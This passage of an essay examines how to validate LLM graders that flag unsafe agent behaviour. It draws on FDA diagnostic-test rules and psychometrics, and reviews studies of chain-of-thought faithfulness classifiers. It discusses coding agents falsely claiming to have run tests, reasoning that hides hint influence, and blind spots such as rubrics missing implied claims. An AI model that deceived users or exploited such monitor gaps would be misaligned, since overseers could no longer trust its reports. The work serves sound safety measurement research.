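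The team also found flaws that its reviewers would have struggled to find, or could not have found, without help. Strictly blind labels would have missed more flaws, which is a good reason to show reviewers the graders' output. A team can still get an independent comparison with the grader by saving each reviewer's blind label before showing them the output. If it records any later changes separately, it can also see how much the output helped or swayed the reviewer.

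Mohl and colleagues recommend using the graders to find suspicious transcripts for people to check. Their results support that use better than publishing a rate based on the raw flags. On guessing, GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 93% of cases and about six in ten of its flags were correct, so checking them would be a good use of a reviewer's time. On broken tools, only about one flag in six was correct.

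### How transcripts differ from patients

No laboratory test can settle whether an answer is deceptive in the way that a biopsy can usually settle whether a patient has cancer. But some medical standards also rest on judgment. FDA's examples of reference standards include diagnosing lupus by guidelines that rheumatologists wrote, and the agency accepts that a standard's status depends on opinion and practice in the field. If no standard exists, FDA suggests having an expert panel construct one without using the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

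If even that is impossible, FDA advises companies to do the same calculations but call the results positive and negative percent agreement instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". The team in the running example would then report 90% positive agreement (18/20) with its own labels. Changing the terms takes no extra work and makes clear to readers that the number depends on who wrote the labels.

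Some unsafe behaviour can be checked against a firmer standard than human judgement. In the running example, the agent's command log shows whether it ran the tests, so people only have to judge whether it claimed to have run them. Where no such record exists, independent and blind labelling matters more, because nothing else will expose an error that the labeller and the grader share.

Graders are also much easier to rerun than medical tests. Patients drop out of studies, receive treatment between the test and the diagnosis, and sometimes suffer harm from the procedure. STARD has items on all of these problems. A saved transcript doesn't change, so researchers can run a grader on it again at any time. Outside validation should also be easier, since another organisation needs only the prompt and access to the same model to test the grader on its own transcripts.

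Graders are also easy to revise, which makes selection inflation worse. A manufacturer can't easily reformulate a blood test dozens of times, as Hu and Tang's program did with its instructions. Fixing the prompt and threshold in advance therefore matters more for graders than for most medical tests. Bossuyt and colleagues also ask for a study's registration number, because registering a study before it starts helps prevent selective reporting. A safety team could do the same by publishing a dated copy of its prompt, threshold and planned analysis before anyone scores the test set.

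FDA's formulas assume that each patient contributes a single sample, whereas variants of one scenario are more like repeated samples from the same patient.

The expectation that one good validation will last is the hardest rule to apply to safety graders. The patients who take a clinical test next year will be much like this year's, but a new AI model may write differently and misbehave in ways the old one did not. The grader can also change if a company updates the model that runs it. Following FDA's advice strictly would require a new validation for each change, and few teams could label enough unsafe transcripts every time.

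The team can still label a small random batch of transcripts from each new model, using the same blind procedure. The batch will usually contain too few unsafe transcripts to estimate sensitivity again, but it could reveal a fault that affects many transcripts, such as GPT-5.4's misreading of the customer conversations in Tau2.

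## What psychometrics would require

Psychologists have to validate tests of qualities such as anxiety or aptitude, which, like deception, they can't confirm in a laboratory. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has rules for checking scores on new people and methods for checking whether a test measures what its name suggests.

### Cureton's random test

In "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney" (1950), Edward Cureton described a mock test whose items were tags that fell at random. He kept the items that happened to match students' grades, then scored the same students on those items. The test's validity coefficient, its correlation with the grades, was high, although the tags carried no information about the students. Cureton called such estimates "baloney", as Vul and Pashler (2012) recount in *Voodoo and circularity errors*.

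A calculation with round numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose 30 students take a test of 80 items, each decided by a coin toss. By chance, an item's correlation with grades will typically be about 0.19 above or below zero. The tester keeps the 20 strongest items and reverses the scoring of those that ran the wrong way, which leaves items with an average correlation of about 0.31. The correlation between the total score and the grades is then roughly

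20 × 0.31 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.31²) = 0.82

Two kept items have a correlation of 0.31² because both happen to match the same grades. In a new class, their expected correlation is zero.

The high score here is the sum of small chance gains on 20 items, none of which looks impressive alone. This is closer to editing a rubric than to picking one of ten finished prompts. A rubric with 20 exceptions, each kept because it fixed an error on the gold set, can accumulate selection inflation in the same way.

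Psychologists had known for years that such scores shrink on new data. De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, trace the problem back to Selmer Larson, who worked out a correction formula in 1931. Later formulas relied on assumptions that real data often violated, so many researchers tested their predictor weights on a second sample instead. In 1951, Charles Mosier wrote that the effectiveness of a weighted set of predictors "must be determined on a separate, independent sample". He also proposed an early form of cross-validation, which split the data into two groups.

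Test developers still work this way. For a science test used in medical school admissions, *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat* describes choosing the 33 items that best predicted success in one sample and then testing that selection on another. But the error still occurs. Vul and Pashler surveyed brain-imaging studies of social behaviour and found that more than half of the reported correlations came from brain regions that the researchers had picked for their high correlations.

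### Reliability and validity

Testing on a new sample would have exposed Cureton's test, whose scores had no connection with grades, but it would not expose a test that consistently measures the wrong thing. Psychologists therefore separate reliability, which is how consistent a test's scores are, from validity, which is how well those scores support the meaning people give them. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* illustrates the difference with a measuring tape, which would give very consistent readings if used to measure a table's colour.

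In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and

Reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A "true score" is the average score a person or transcript would get over many repeated measurements. The name is misleading because that average includes any error repeated in every measurement. If a grader wrongly passes every transcript with an implied claim to have run the tests, the true scores for those transcripts are also passes, and the grader's reliability can still be perfect.

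Meaningless questions can produce consistent scores. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered a questionnaire about whether intelligence can change, with "intelligence" replaced by the nonsense word "gavagai". The answers had high internal consistency, meaning people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. The respondents may have guessed a meaning from the rest of the sentence, but the statistics could not show what it was.

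A grader's agreement with its own team's labels is mostly evidence of reliability, because the team and the grader apply one definition to the same transcripts. They resemble two versions of a single test. High agreement, including a high kappa, shows that the definition gives repeatable results, but it is much weaker evidence that a transcript that fits the definition is deceptive.

### Stating the claim before testing it

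The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, treat validity as a property of an interpretation and not of a test. A grader can't be valid in general. It may be valid for finding transcripts that people should read and invalid for estimating how often an agent lies. Developers should therefore state how they intend readers to interpret a score, then gather evidence for that interpretation. The *Standards* describe five kinds of evidence, and the running example's grader could have some of each:

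| Kind of evidence | Example for the grader of false claims about tests |
|---|---|
| Test content | The rubric covers implied claims as well as explicit ones |
| Response process | The grader flags a transcript because of the false claim, not because of its style |
| Internal structure | The rubric's criteria relate to one another as the definition predicts |
| Relation to other variables | Flags match the command logs and don't depend on transcript length |
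| Consequences of testing | Using the flagged rate in release decisions does not teach developers to hide the behaviour from the grader |

The team's F1 of 0.90 is evidence about relation to other variables, but the other variable here is a set of labels that the team's own members wrote. Few studies supply all five kinds of evidence. *A new tool for assessing short debriefings after immersive simulation*, which validates a scale for rating training sessions, goes through all five and says that relation to other variables is beyond its scope. This shows readers which evidence is missing, which they usually can't tell when a study reports only an F1.

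How much evidence a team needs depends partly on whether the truth can be checked directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a test needs construct validation when it is meant to measure a quality that no accepted procedure defines. The claim "The agent reported a test run that does not appear in its log" can mostly be checked against the log. "The agent deceived the user" also involves the agent's intentions and what the user understood, so a single comparison cannot validate that judgment.

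The psychometrician Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. The developer writes out each inference between the raw observation and the final claim, then looks for evidence on each one. For the claim that a coding agent deceives users in 3% of its work, the chain might be:

1. Scoring: the grader's verdict on each transcript is what the rubric requires.
2. Generalisation: the rate would be similar with other transcripts of the same kind, and with other reasonable wordings of the prompt.
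3. Extrapolation: the behaviour in these test scenarios matches the agent's behaviour with real users, and what the rubric counts is deception.
4. Decision: a rate of 3% is low enough, or too high, for the planned release.

The F1 of 0.90 is mainly evidence about scoring. If the scenarios are unrealistic, even a perfect F1 would not support the claim about real users, because an argument of this kind is only as strong as its weakest inference.

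### Three classifiers and one name

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much a measurement can depend on what its rubric counts. The study measures whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, which here means that it acknowledges a hint that influenced the answer. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young ran three classifiers on all 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer.

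One classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A second, the pipeline, ran the same search and sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. A third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The pattern search classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 4 69.7%. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the pipeline and Sonnet 4, since their 95% intervals are 81.9–83.3% and 68.8–70.6%.

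Much of the gap came from sycophancy hints, which attribute the wrong answer to someone such as a professor. A model's reasoning might mention the professor's suggestion, work through the chemistry and then state that the same answer was reached independently. The pattern search classifies this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because it does not present the hint as a reason for the answer.

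| Kind of hint | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet 4 | Cases only the pipeline called faithful | Cases only Sonnet 4 called faithful | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
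| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. An earlier study reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's pipeline gave 94.8% for the same model and Sonnet 4 gave 74.8%, though differences in prompts and model versions may explain part of the spread.

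Young argues that the classifiers measured different things, mention and dependence, and that the gap between their results is not measurement error. This is convincing for sycophancy, where 883 disagreements went one way and two went the other. It is less convincing for grader hints, where the disagreements went both ways in similar numbers, as ordinary mistakes would. The panel also received at most 4,000 characters of a model's thinking, so it may have missed some acknowledgements. Without human labels, Young could not separate differences in definition from errors. The pattern search's published rates for the five kinds of hint also average about 82%, which does not fit its overall figure of 74.4%, though the other two classifiers' figures are consistent.

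A reader who saw only one classifier's results would have no sign of any of this. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that produced the traces, reports faithfulness from 39.7% to 89.9% across the twelve models, as classified by Sonnet 4. The pipeline's figures would have run from 37.1% to 98.9%, with a different model at the top. The study also found that the text a classifier reads matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers.

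### What one definition's gold set would have missed

If a team had defined faithfulness as mentioning the hint and labelled the sycophancy traces as the pipeline did, the pipeline would have an F1 of 1.00, with unfaithful traces counted as positives. If the team had labelled them as Sonnet 4 did, the same verdicts would have an F1 of 0.11, because the pipeline flagged only 54 of the 937 traces that Sonnet 4 labelled unfaithful.

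The team could not have detected the problem from the gold set in either case. Labelling 2,000 traces instead of 50 would have made the F1 estimate more precise, and a held-out test set would have confirmed it. Independent labellers using the same written definition would probably have agreed with one another.

Labelling ten traces under both definitions might have been enough to find the problem. The pipeline and Sonnet 4 disagreed on 43.5% of the sycophancy cases, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly have included at least one disagreement. The team would then have had to decide which definition its readers would assume.

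### Generalizability theory

Classical reliability puts all inconsistency into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s, divides it by source, so that a team can see what to collect more of. It works in four steps:

1. Decide what the scores should distinguish. Here it is several agents' tendency to make false claims, which the grader scores from 1 to 10.
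2. List the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the scenarios (items), the models that run the grader prompt (raters) and the wording of the prompt.
3. Score every combination and use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation each source causes.
4. Divide each source of error by the number of conditions the team plans to average over. This predicts the error of designs that the team has not yet tried.

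The variances below are invented:

| Source of variation | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.50 | Real differences between agents |
| Scenario | 1.00 | Some scenarios raise every agent's score |
| Rater | 0.10 | Some raters are harsher on every agent |
| Prompt | 0.30 | Some wordings are harsher on every agent |
| Agent × scenario | 2.00 | Agents do badly in different scenarios |
| Agent × rater | 0.05 | A rater is harsher on some agents |
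| Agent × prompt | 0.10 | A wording is harsher on some agents |
| Everything else | 1.50 | Treated here as random noise |

With ten scenarios, one rater and one prompt, the error variance for comparing agents is 2.00/10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 1.50/10, or 0.50. A harsh prompt does not affect this comparison if it is equally harsh on every agent. It does affect an agent's own score, so the error in that score also includes 1.00/10 + 0.10 + 0.30, for a total of 1.00. Dividing the agent variance by itself plus the error gives a coefficient between 0 and 1, which works like a reliability:

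| Design | Comparing agents | One agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 1 rater, 1 prompt | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 scenarios, 3 raters, 1 prompt | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 10 scenarios, 1 rater, 3 prompts | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 30 scenarios, 1 rater, 1 prompt | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Each of the last three designs uses three times as many verdicts as the first. A team that wants to rank agents gains most from adding scenarios, while one that wants to publish a single agent's score gains slightly more from adding prompts than scenarios. Adding raters helps least in both cases, because the raters in this example hardly differ. The same method works for human labellers, and a team could use it to decide whether to collect its next 50 labels on new transcripts or as second opinions on transcripts it has already labelled.

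Young's published rates allow a rough version of this analysis. If we treat the pipeline and Sonnet 4 as two raters of twelve models, about 61% of the variance in the faithfulness rates comes from differences between the models and 21% from one classifier being more lenient overall. The remaining 18% comes almost entirely from the classifiers rating different models higher. Each rate rests on at least 554 traces, so collecting more would barely help. These shares are imprecise because the estimate of how much classifiers vary is based on only two.

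Averaging over more classifiers, as the theory would suggest, would be a mistake here because it requires raters that are interchangeable measures of the same quality. An average of "mentions the hint" and "depends on the hint" would be more stable than either rate, but it would measure neither. The theory also can't detect a fault that every condition shares. If all the raters and prompts use a definition that omits implied claims, the omission adds no variance and doesn't lower the coefficients.

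### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a related method for autograders. They fit a regression, a Bayesian generalised linear model, in which each score depends on properties of the scorer, such as whether it is a person or a language model, and of the item, such as its length or the model that wrote it. They use the same regression to estimate the size of each effect, with its uncertainty, and to answer the study's main question about the models. The regression can show how raters differ, for example that the grader is harsher than people on long answers, whereas generalizability theory would show that they vary.

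In the running example, the team could use the model to test whether the grader treats two agents equally. Suppose people flag 10% of the transcripts from each agent, but the grader flags 12% from the old agent and 20% from the new one. The model would include one term for the grader's overall harshness and another for its extra harshness on the new agent. The second term multiplies the odds of a flag by about 1.8. With 50 transcripts from each agent, and if all the verdicts were independent, a rough 95% interval for this multiplier would run from 0.3 to 10. The actual interval would be narrower because people and the grader score the same transcripts, but it would probably still be too wide to rule out equal treatment.

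The interval is useful because it shows that the team has not established equal treatment, though a high overall agreement score might have suggested that it had. But the framework compares graders with people, so it can't detect errors that both make.

### Whether validation can keep up

Developers can reasonably object that all this takes too long. Test publishers may spend years on an exam that thousands of people will sit, but a safety team may have only weeks before a release, and a validation finished after the release decision can't inform it.

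Kane's approach is a partial answer because the evidence a team needs depends on what it claims. "This prompt flagged 9% of 10,000 transcripts" requires only an accurate record of the run. "Our team would label about 3% of these transcripts as false claims" requires a random sample of blind labels. "The agent deceives users 3% of the time" requires evidence for every step of the inference, including the definition of deception and the realism of the scenarios. A team with little time can publish a narrower claim.

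Young recommends publishing the full grader prompt, running at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results. The range is informative only if the classifiers use different reasonable definitions of the property they grade. Running another classifier can be cheap. Sonnet 4's verdicts on all 10,276 traces cost $48.99, or about half a cent each.

Narrowing the claim works less well when someone has to act on the number. A company deciding whether to release an agent needs to know whether it will deceive users, however narrowly the claim is worded. If the company treats "our prompt flagged 9%" as a measurement of deception, it is making the broader claim without the evidence for it. The team can at least list the inferences it did not test, so that whoever approves the release knows which ones they are assuming.
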